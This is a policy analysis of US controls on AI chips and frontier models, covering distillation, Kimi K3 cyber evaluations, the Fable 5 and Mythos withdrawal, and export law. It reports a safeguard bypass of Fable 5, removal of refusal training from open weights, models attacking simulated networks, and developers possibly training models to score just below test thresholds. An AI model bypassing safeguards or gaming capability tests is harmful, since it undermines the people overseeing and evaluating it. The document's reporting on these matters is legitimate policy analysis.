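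The effect on models is much less clear. AI Frontiers concluded in 2025 that the controls had not seriously slowed improvements in the quality of Chinese models. Analysts have since measured a lag of several months behind American models, which would be unlikely if the chip shortage were crippling. Media reports suggested that up to 80% of China's AI chips were unused. Some of these were in badly run data centres belonging to state-owned firms, which may have bought chips because the controls had made them politically desirable.

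DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the bans on advanced chips were a bigger problem for the company than money. After releasing its R1 model in early 2025, DeepSeek had to restrict access to its API, presumably because it had too few chips to meet demand. Qian argues that the supply of advanced chips and memory is what limits China's computing power, and that the country's abundant electricity can't make up for a shortage of either.

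China can have idle chips and a chip shortage at the same time, because a badly managed cluster in a provincial data centre is of little use to a laboratory in Beijing. More importantly, the controls had never cut Chinese developers off from American chips, since they could buy downgraded ones, rent good ones abroad or smuggle them. Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate* reports that in August 2026 the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips barred from export to China. Moonshot had not responded. If the accusation is true, Kimi K3 is evidence of weak enforcement and not a good test of how well Chinese developers can do without American chips.

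The November rule should be a better test, and its first effects look substantial. People familiar with Moonshot's operations told Reuters that losing all overseas computing could lengthen the time between the company's major releases from six months to a year or more, and that Kimi K4 might be delayed until mid-2027. Moonshot has reportedly abandoned a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia and is looking for capacity in Europe, where the new limit also applies.

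A longer release cycle adds to the capability lag even if each new model is as close to the frontier as the last. A developer's newest model is, on average, half a cycle old, so lengthening the cycle from six months to twelve adds about three months to the average lag and six months to the lag just before a new release. Other Chinese developers would partly fill the longer gaps between releases with their own models.

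Zhipu (Z.ai) is weaker evidence for the rule. It had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November and had not done so by the 26th, but the rule had been in force for only a week by then. One of Reuters' sources blamed the delay partly on American companies' defences against distillation, and expected the new restrictions to delay the release further, into 2027. Meanwhile, the company released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model, and said that a new design let it match models about three or four times its size.

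Tighter controls also give Chinese companies more reason to make Huawei's chips work. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, but China's industry to become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs. A near-frontier model trained entirely on Chinese chips would be strong evidence that the chip controls are becoming less effective.

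### Chips and models compared

Most of what makes the chip controls work, where they do work, is missing for models.

| | Advanced chips | Weights | Hosted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers | TSMC makes almost all leading AI chips, with tools from a few allied countries | More than a dozen developers in the United States and China | The same developers, often through cloud companies |
| Cost of copying | A factory, its tools and years of experience | Almost nothing | Users get answers, from which they can copy part of the ability |
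| Useful life | Several years | Months at the frontier, longer for routine work | Months, but the provider keeps replacing the model |
| Substitutes | Huawei's chips, which are slower and scarce | Open-weight models some months behind | The same open-weight models, or a rival's service |
| Ease of detection | Fairly easy for large shipments, harder for rented use | Hard once a copy has left the developer | The provider sees the requests, but not always who is behind them |
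| Good or service | A good, which its owner can rent out | A file | A service |

The number of makers determines who has to cooperate. Washington could slow China's chip industry with the help of the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, which all depend on the United States for their security. A comparable agreement on models would need China's consent, because the next-best developers are in China.

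The physical difference between chips and model weights is just as important. About 758 H100s fill some 95 servers, which weigh around twelve tonnes and draw close to a megawatt of power. Customs officers can inspect the servers, and people nearby can hear their cooling systems. By contrast, Kimi K3's weights could be sent over a 10-gigabit internet connection in about 21 minutes.

Chips also stay valuable for longer than models. The H100 dates from 2022, and access to 758 of them is still a security matter under American rules. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world for general ability in July 2026 and ninth by September. A two-month licensing review delays a chip that the buyer will use for years, but a better model may come out before a review of the same length is finished.

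Hosted models are easier to control than chips in one respect, because a state can withdraw a hosted model the day it decides to, whereas chips in a foreign data centre keep running. But it is much harder for the state to prevent someone else from offering the same capability.

### How an ability spreads

The most complete way to obtain a rival's model is to steal the weights. The thief gets everything the model can do without paying to train it or being monitored by the developer. To serve millions of customers, a developer has to keep the weights on many machines, and they could leak through any of those machines or any employee with access. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online.

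Export licences do little to prevent the theft of model weights directly, because thieves will ignore a licence requirement. They can prevent a developer from putting weights in a poorly protected data centre abroad, but the US government gave up that power when it removed ECCN 4E091. Chip controls help a little more, because anyone who steals a frontier model still needs many chips to run it at scale.

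Distillation copies less of a model than stealing its weights would, but it requires no break-in. A developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. The new model learns only from those answers, so it may become good at a kind of programming that the stronger model performed thousands of times without gaining abilities that the answers never showed. Laboratories also distil their own large models to make cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling someone else's model without permission.

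American companies say that Chinese developers distill American models on a huge scale. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its models to suspected distillation campaigns by developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. The FBI, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA made a similar accusation that month. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and credits changes to the model's architecture.

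The number of exchanges is evidence of the effort put into distillation, but it does not establish how much of a model's ability came from it. The effect of safeguards on Moonshot is better evidence that distillation helps. According to Reuters' source, the safeguards slowed Moonshot down, and it began distilling from Google's and Meta's models when data from Anthropic and OpenAI became difficult to obtain. Moonshot's switch also means that protection is only as good as the safeguards on the least protected strong model, wherever it is.

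Distillation doesn't remove the need for computing power. Chan told VOA that it mainly affects post-training and the smaller releases between flagship models, while a new flagship needs a large pretraining run and the chips for it. Defences against distillation should therefore have an effect sooner than the November rule, but the rule should have a larger effect.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, no one needs to steal or imitate the model. The developer can no longer oversee the copies, and anyone with the weights can usually undo the training that taught the model to refuse harmful requests, as UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out. Publication also lets safety researchers study how the model works.

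Since a release can't be recalled, the developer has to decide beforehand what the model should be able to do. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 by removing material related to cyber attacks from the training data and environments, as The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* reports. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a version without the precautions. The filtered model still did better than its predecessor. The filtering was a Chinese company's own choice, and it slowed the spread of the ability somewhat.

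OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly asked the US government to consider restricting the release of open models built through unauthorised distillation. Such a restriction could keep American cloud companies from offering a Chinese model, but it could not stop a Chinese developer such as Moonshot from publishing its model's weights in Beijing.

### Kimi K3 and the length of the lag

If an ability eventually spreads whatever a government does, what matters is how long it takes. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, before Moonshot published the weights. Their test is still the most careful public measurement for a Chinese model near the frontier.

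The 41 browser flaws in the test come from Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench benchmark. After finding a flaw, an attacker still has to turn it into something useful. ExploitBench measures how serious an outcome a model can achieve, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker likes. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the best earlier open-weight model (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

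The institutes also gave Kimi K3 a foothold in The Last Ones, AISI's easier simulated network, which has about 20 machines. Taking over the network requires 32 steps and would occupy a human expert for roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack once, which shows that it can take over at least some small and poorly defended networks without help once it is inside.

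The gap between Kimi K3 and the American models is probably real, since it appeared in two quite different tests, but its size is uncertain. Because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes ran only some of their usual tests. Their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability rests on ExploitBench alone, while their estimates for other models draw on many more tasks. On the scale they use, 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, so a model 400 points above one that solves half of a set of tasks would solve about 91% of them. Kimi K3's score has the widest margin of error of any model in the comparison.

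The comparison also depends on who is using the models. The institutes tested the American models with safeguards switched off, but ordinary customers get them with safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. For someone without special access, the American models' advantage could therefore be smaller than their lead in the scores, or Kimi K3 could even be more useful for attacks.

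The institutes did not express the result as a lag in months. UK AISI had estimated a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 by finding the earlier closed model with the same score and counting the months between the two. The four-month figure came from 70 short tasks and the seven-month figure from The Last Ones, a simulated network. UK AISI has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks, so it treats the result from The Last Ones as weaker evidence.

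For Kimi K3, the method gives different results for different abilities. Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, was the first model to complete The Last Ones, and Kimi K3 did so about three months later, though less reliably. No lag can be calculated for exploits that let an attacker run any code, because Kimi K3 produced none. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain this weakness. If the American models' safeguards blocked most requests for exploits, a model distilled from them would have few such answers to learn from, but nobody has tested this explanation.

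Estimates from later in 2026 are somewhat longer. In September, Mozilla estimated that open-weight models generally lag by three to six months, and in November, Tom's Hardware said the lag could reach nine months if the new chip rule and the defences against distillation held. That forecast is reasonable, but Sebastian Raschka's early December figure of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro does not yet support it. The releases planned for early 2027 will be more informative, because Chinese developers will have done more of the training after the restrictions began to constrain them.

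### Why a limit of 10²⁶ operations would have missed its target

Even a government that wanted to license the export of weights would have to define which weights need a license. The Diffusion Rule used training computation because it was the best simple proxy available in January 2025. A run of 10²⁶ operations was very expensive, and only the leading companies could attempt one.

Training compute has become a poorer proxy for capability. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. A control set at 10²⁶ operations to cover the world's most capable models would therefore have missed most of the 2026 models from one of the two or three leading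 developers.

One cause is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, and perhaps tenfold or more, though the evidence is very uncertain. If it fell threefold each year, a developer could match a model that once took 10²⁶ operations with about 1.1 × 10²⁵, a ninth as many, after two years.

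Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is scored on its results, weakens the proxy further. Kaplan discussed it in response to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies agree on a limit to pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first phase of training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit on loss would therefore have applied to GPT-4.5 before it applied to the more capable o3. A limit on total operations would count the computation spent on reinforcement learning, but it also would not measure how well a developer used that computation.

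Lowering the limit every year would help for a while, but it would also cover more and more models that pose no particular danger. The limit would also be difficult to enforce, because only the developer knows how many operations were used to train a model, whereas an inspector can count the chips in a data centre.

Kaplan would rather have companies and auditors measure what a model can do after training, including whether it can evade monitoring. Such tests track the danger more closely than a count of operations, but they take time and expertise, and their results are open to dispute, unlike a chip's speed. When the US government did restrict models, in June 2026, it required licences for two named products of one company rather than reviving the limit on operations.

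## How did the US government come to decide who may use certain models?

The Trump administration began by dismantling federal oversight of AI. In its first week, in January 2025, it rescinded a Biden order under which the Commerce Department was to collect the results of developers' safety tests, as Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts. Seventeen months later, OpenAI's customers needed government clearance to use its newest model. This change came about through a contract dispute, an executive order, a letter to one company and a request to another, without Congress passing a law.

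### The Pentagon contract

Anthropic had supplied the US military since June 2024 and describes itself as the first frontier developer to put models on the government's classified networks. By early 2026 the company and the Pentagon were negotiating new terms. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic asked for exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

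Anthropic (2026) argued in *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that current models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. It added that, to its knowledge, its exceptions for these two uses had never affected a government mission. According to *The Pentagon Designated Anthropic as a ‘Supply Chain Risk’* (2026), the administration objected that a private company was making military policy in place of the government by insisting on exceptions. Dario Amodei replied that operational decisions belong to the military and that the exceptions concerned only broad categories of use.

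The administration had a point, since a supplier that rules out a whole category of use constrains policy. But the Pentagon could buy from other suppliers, and it announced a deal with OpenAI at about the time the talks with Anthropic collapsed.

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, said he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. CTV News reported that no American company had publicly received that label before. Hegseth also declared that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. The formal letter arrived on 4 March. *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) interprets it as much narrower than Hegseth's declaration, covering only the use of Claude in work on Pentagon contracts, so that an aircraft manufacturer could still use Claude for its payroll software.

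With the United States at war with Iran, Amodei offered to keep supplying the military at nominal cost during the transition. MeriTalk reports that Anthropic also filed two lawsuits alleging illegal retaliation. The courts have since disagreed about the designation.

However severe, this was a decision by a customer about what to buy. Anthropic could still sell to everyone else.

### Who gets Mythos?

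In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to 12 American technology and financial firms so that they could repair their own systems before attackers had similar tools. It then added about 40 more American software companies in consultation with US security agencies.

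Foreign governments and companies also wanted access, and the list of recipients caused friction. Herrera and Nolan, drawing partly on the Washington Post, report that Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and that the administration approved it. Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of having ties to China.

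A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. Some reports identified the firm as SK Telecom, which denied any link to China. By then the list had damaged trust, and the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Anthropic had released its next model.

In the spring of 2026, the US government was already helping to decide who could use a frontier model. The developer, Anthropic, cooperated and had its own reasons to want advice from security agencies.

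### Executive Order 14409

Mythos also changed minds in the White House about reviewing models before release, but the terms took time to agree. A draft order that Trump declined to sign in May would have given the government access to new models for 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. TAG24's *Trump gives government access to powerful AI models with new executive order* reports that technology companies wanted 14 days. It also cites press accounts that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, called Trump to warn that the measure would slow American companies in the race with China.

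On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). In broad terms, the government develops a classified test of cyber abilities, and the director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and may choose those partners together with the government. The 30-day limit applies only to the period before release to partners, so the public could wait longer.

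Section 3(c) of the order also provides that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. This disclaimer applies only to section 3, so officials keep whatever powers other laws give them, and section 5 expressly preserves those powers. Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, saw a danger even in the voluntary part of the order, because a government that helps choose the first users could favour some companies over others.

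Three days later the administration issued a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that addressed the problem the Pentagon had seen in its contract with Anthropic. According to Just Security, the memo directed security agencies to ensure that no company could, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on.

### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5, with safeguards meant to block dangerous cybersecurity work, went on general sale. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that the government had not objected. Another source told Reuters that the government had approved the release.

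Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about another matter, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

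The two sides disagree about what happened next. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday, 12 June, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both versions, citing a national security threat that it did not explain. A source also told Herrera and Nolan there was no earlier warning.

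At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an is-informed letter, which lets the department impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately, without publishing a rule. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard. It also threatened criminal and civil penalties.

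The rule on deemed exports made this requirement far broader than a ban on foreign sales. It covered, for example, a French engineer working in Chicago, as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not cover American citizens in the United States. However, *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the letter took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it could not serve Americans separately. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone, though its other models stayed available.

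### Why the government acted

Officials and people close to them gave several slightly different reasons for the restrictions. In the letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Bloomberg's reporters also saw a copy and wrote that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions, although the letter cited laws on foreign military intelligence. Lutnick probably named the type of risk without giving evidence for it, which would also fit Anthropic's complaint that the letter contained no specific details.

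Sacks gave a fuller account the next day, reported in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found the flaw, and that the administration asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said Amodei refused and the government then "reluctantly" issued the control. He denied any connection with the earlier disputes and said the restriction could end once Anthropic fixed the flaw. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official who also blamed the company's response.

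Anthropic (2026) argued in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that the flaw was narrow, because the bypass had revealed only minor software weaknesses that other public models could also find. It said that no developer can yet make safeguards perfect, so withdrawing models over flaws like this one would halt nearly all new releases if the standard applied to everyone. Anthropic later reported that several less capable models had found the same weaknesses in its tests, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that Lutnick had no power to withdraw.

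More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and thought the government had overreacted to it. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, also agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extremely strong.

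The public evidence supports Anthropic's position on the specific flaw, but it does not fully address the officials' concern. Anthropic measured what the bypass had actually produced, while the administration was worried about what a model with Mythos's abilities might do if its safeguards failed more completely. An official told Axios that rival models were not a national security threat because they had not passed the level Mythos set. Someone who accepts that view will not be reassured to learn that GPT-5.5 can find the same minor weaknesses. But nobody has publicly shown a bypass of Fable 5 that unlocked those greater abilities, and a rule requiring developers to fix every flaw or withdraw the model would be very hard for any of them to satisfy.

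The flaw also does not explain why the letter covered Mythos 5. That version had fewer safeguards by design, and Anthropic relied instead on choosing its users carefully. The earlier quarrel over the access list is a better explanation. Semafor's reporting, as relayed by Tom's Hardware, supports it. A source said that the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had obtained access to Mythos. Anthropic responded that officials had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the flaw.

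It is harder to tell whether the Pentagon dispute also played a part. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, accepts that another government might legitimately have done the same, but argues that the history of hostility gives little reason to assume this one acted in good faith. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, found the decision "baffling" because the administration was cutting off close allies from American models while loosening controls on advanced chip sales to China.

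### Back online

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend to meet officials, which they did almost daily. Lutnick made the first concession on 26 June, lifting the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for Anthropic's own foreign staff and for organisations named in an annex to a new letter, including their foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the annex covered more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies. Allied governments and companies that had been using Mythos were still cut off. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He also left the controls on Fable 5 in place.

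On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after three days of public availability and nearly three weeks offline. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported bypass in over 99% of cases but also led to more refusals of harmless coding requests.

According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had also agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic did not keep its commitments. Bove (2026) reports that Lutnick, on X, described the two weeks of work as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic's own list of commitments included giving the government earlier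 access to its most advanced models and providing computing power for government testing.

The government kept a role after the licence requirement ended. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with officials on expanding access to Mythos 5 among its other partners at home and abroad.

### OpenAI's limited release

OpenAI had its own new model, GPT-5.6, ready in the last week of June. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked the company to release it first to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

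OpenAI agreed and began the limited release on 26 June. Quartz (2026) reports that the release was to start with 20 partners and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees the government was approving access customer by customer. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) describes OpenAI sharing names and the government giving feedback. The strongest version of GPT-5.6 had not reached the level of cyber risk that OpenAI classes as critical. In tests on two web browsers, it found flaws and some components of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack on its own.

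OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, but its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* argued against making such a process the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, defenders and partners abroad. Altman called the limited preview "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, 12 days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

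The request to OpenAI makes it less likely that the June controls were purely a punishment for Anthropic, because Altman was on much better terms with the White House. But the administration treated the companies differently. It sent OpenAI a request before its launch, which gave the company time to plan, while it sent Anthropic an order after its launch that took effect the same day.

### The unpublished framework and the November models

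The executive order's 60-day period ended at the beginning of August. On 3 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that officials would discuss it with companies the next day, but gave no details. The framework was still unpublished in October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had been given access to it or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

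Keeping the cyber test classified may be sensible, because publishing it would help developers train models to score just below the threshold. That argument hardly applies to the rest of the framework. The government could publish how long a review takes, how it chooses partners and what a company can do if it disagrees, without revealing anything about the test.

The releases of November 2026 looked more ordinary. On 9 November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* announced that Fable 5.2 was generally available and that organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research could apply for Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was also in public use that month. Both companies were now selling more capable models than those that had alarmed officials in June. Because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell from a normal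 launch whether officials reviewed a model beforehand or asked for changes.

### "Voluntary" or "de facto licensing"?

A licensing system requires companies to get permission before they act and penalises those that act without it. It usually also has published criteria and a way to appeal. The administration argues that it has no such system, based on the text of the executive order and the companies' consent. No public rule requires developers to submit their models, and OpenAI agreed to a request that it could in principle have refused. Companies also have their own reasons to cooperate. Anthropic has long supported government testing and wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, though under a law with clear and fair procedures.

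Critics from different political camps still call the arrangement licensing. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab described it to Fortune as "a backdoor licensing regime", and Ball called it an informal one without consistent rules. Adam Conner, who wrote both the Lawfare article and the Center for American Progress analysis, argues that the June controls are an implicit threat to any developer that declines a request.

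The sequence of events supports Conner. The White House asked OpenAI to limit its release less than two weeks after the Commerce Department had forced a competitor's models offline within hours, and it would be surprising if OpenAI had ignored that. The government official who spoke to Axios in June provided better evidence, saying that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration before release. If that was the policy, participation was not really optional for the most capable models.

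"De facto licensing" is therefore a fair description of the arrangement in June and July. Officials decided who could use GPT-5.6 and when everyone else could have it, and developers had just seen what might happen if they refused. But developers lacked the protections of licensing, such as known criteria and a right of appeal. The term is harder to apply to November, when leading models went on general sale without a public dispute. The government may have loosened its control, or developers may have reached agreements with officials in private before launching. Releasing a covered model over the government's objection would show which explanation is right, but no developer is publicly known to have tried.

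## Does US law allow the government to restrict a hosted AI model?

American law lets the government stop a company from sending a model's weights abroad. It is much less clear whether the government may stop foreigners from using a model that stays on American computers, and no court has decided the question. Congress has not passed a general law on AI, as Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) notes, so the Commerce Department relied on an export statute for its June 2026 controls. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), Anthropic chose to negotiate over the controls rather than sue. The best arguments about their legality therefore come from legal scholars and one of Anthropic's customers.

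### The statute, the regulations and the letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers "dual-use" items: goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. BIS applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations, which define an export, list the controlled items and restrict some transactions because of who the customer is or what they intend to do.

Part 744 of the regulations, which deals with customers and uses, can apply even to an item that is on no control list. It is the legal basis for is-informed letters like the one Anthropic received. Brian Egan, in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), explains that BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers with suspected links to weapons of mass destruction. BIS does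 not publish the letters but often follows them with a public rule. Nvidia received one in 2025. Egan considered the Anthropic letter unprecedented in breadth because it covered every foreign national in the world.

Commerce Secretary Lutnick cited two provisions in the letter, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines both in detail. The first, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, concerns military-intelligence uses and users from a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The second, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of the 2018 act and allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the second power, according to The Straits Times.

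The military-intelligence rule matches the reason Lutnick gave, but the order he issued was broader than a restriction on Chinese military intelligence. It applied to every company incorporated outside the United States and to individuals such as a dentist in Lisbon. Lutnick also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the two models would make possible.

The government could argue that only a worldwide restriction would work, because a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account from Lisbon as easily as anyone else. Hosted models do have this problem, as the Chinese state-sponsored group that misused Claude in 2025 shows. But the same argument would apply to almost anything sold online, and accepting it would make the regulation's list of countries pointless.

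The emerging-technology provision suits a worldwide order better because it does not depend on a list of countries. But it is still a power to control exports, so the department would have to show that using Fable 5 from abroad involves an export.

### The weights as the export

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), published three days after the letter, University of Minnesota law professor Alan Rozenshtein set out the arguments the government might make. He found the framework plausible on its face and thought the weights fit it most clearly, because they are the technology itself. Sending the weights to a laboratory in Beijing would be an export. Under the rule on deemed exports, letting a foreign engineer in San Francisco work with them probably would be too.

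The trouble with this theory is that ordinary customers never receive the weights, so a control on the weights would mainly affect Anthropic employees who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents. Rozenshtein pointed out that these employees might include the researchers needed to fix the flaw, and that a lasting control would make it hard for American developers to recruit abroad.

### Answers as controlled information

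The government could instead argue that some of a model's answers are exports. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary for the development or use of a controlled item, and controlled items include certain equipment and software for cyber attacks. If a model gives a foreign user working instructions for building one of these tools, the provider has arguably released controlled technology, much as a consultant would by emailing the same instructions.

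This theory avoids the main weakness of the weights theory, because the user plainly receives the answer. But it supports controlling only dangerous answers, and most answers are not dangerous. A bank that asks for help with a bug in its payments program is not obtaining a cyber weapon. To justify cutting off all foreign users, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not keep the dangerous answers from them. Rozenshtein therefore thought the legality of a blanket ban would depend partly on whether the filters worked, which Anthropic and the administration disputed.

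The Harvard Law Review essay raises two further objections. First, Lutnick named the models in his letter, not any category of answers, and he did not identify a controlled item that the answers might help someone build. Second, a user has at most potential access to an answer that the model has not yet written, and BIS has said that potential access to technology is not a release of it.

### Access as such

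Under a third and much broader theory, letting a foreigner use a model counts as exporting the model. Lutnick's order comes closest to this theory, which is the hardest to reconcile with what BIS has said before.

Inside the United States, the deemed export rule applies to a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that a release must reveal the technology. A visitor who briefly sees a controlled machine on a factory tour has not necessarily received anything the regulations cover. A Fable 5 user learns less than that visitor about how the product works, because the user sends a prompt and gets a reply without seeing the weights, architecture or source code.

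BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) confirms that this was still its position in January 2026. Rozenshtein writes that BIS treats foreigners' use of American software over the internet the same way. A hosted model looks like both, because the provider's computers do the work and the customer receives only the result.

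The government's best reply is an argument about distillation. If a user can copy part of a model's ability by collecting enough of its answers, a long series of ordinary exchanges might amount to releasing the technology gradually. Anthropic would find it awkward to dismiss this argument in court, because it has complained about Chinese laboratories distilling its models.

The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people mostly cannot read. The regulations exclude object code from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes recover the source code from it. If giving someone a complete program is not a release despite that possibility, it is hard to see why giving them a model's answers should be one.

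The comparison is persuasive for foreigners in the United States but weaker for users abroad, because sending a controlled program across a border can be an export whether the program is in source code or object code. For a user in Lisbon, the stronger objection is that no copy of the model crosses the border. Even if a court accepted the distillation argument, the argument would more easily support an order against accounts suspected of distillation than one that also covered the dentist.

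### Exceptions and other legal routes

Anthropic could also have argued that Fable 5, which had been on general sale for three days, fell under the regulations' exemption for published software that is widely available. This defence is weakened by Anthropic's likely wish to argue that customers never receive the model, since a company cannot easily have published something that it has kept on its own servers. The exemption would be even harder to apply to Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use.

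The department could have avoided some of these problems by putting models on the control list, but the administration had already abandoned the Biden-era entry for model weights. That entry would have covered the transfer of weights but left remote use unresolved.

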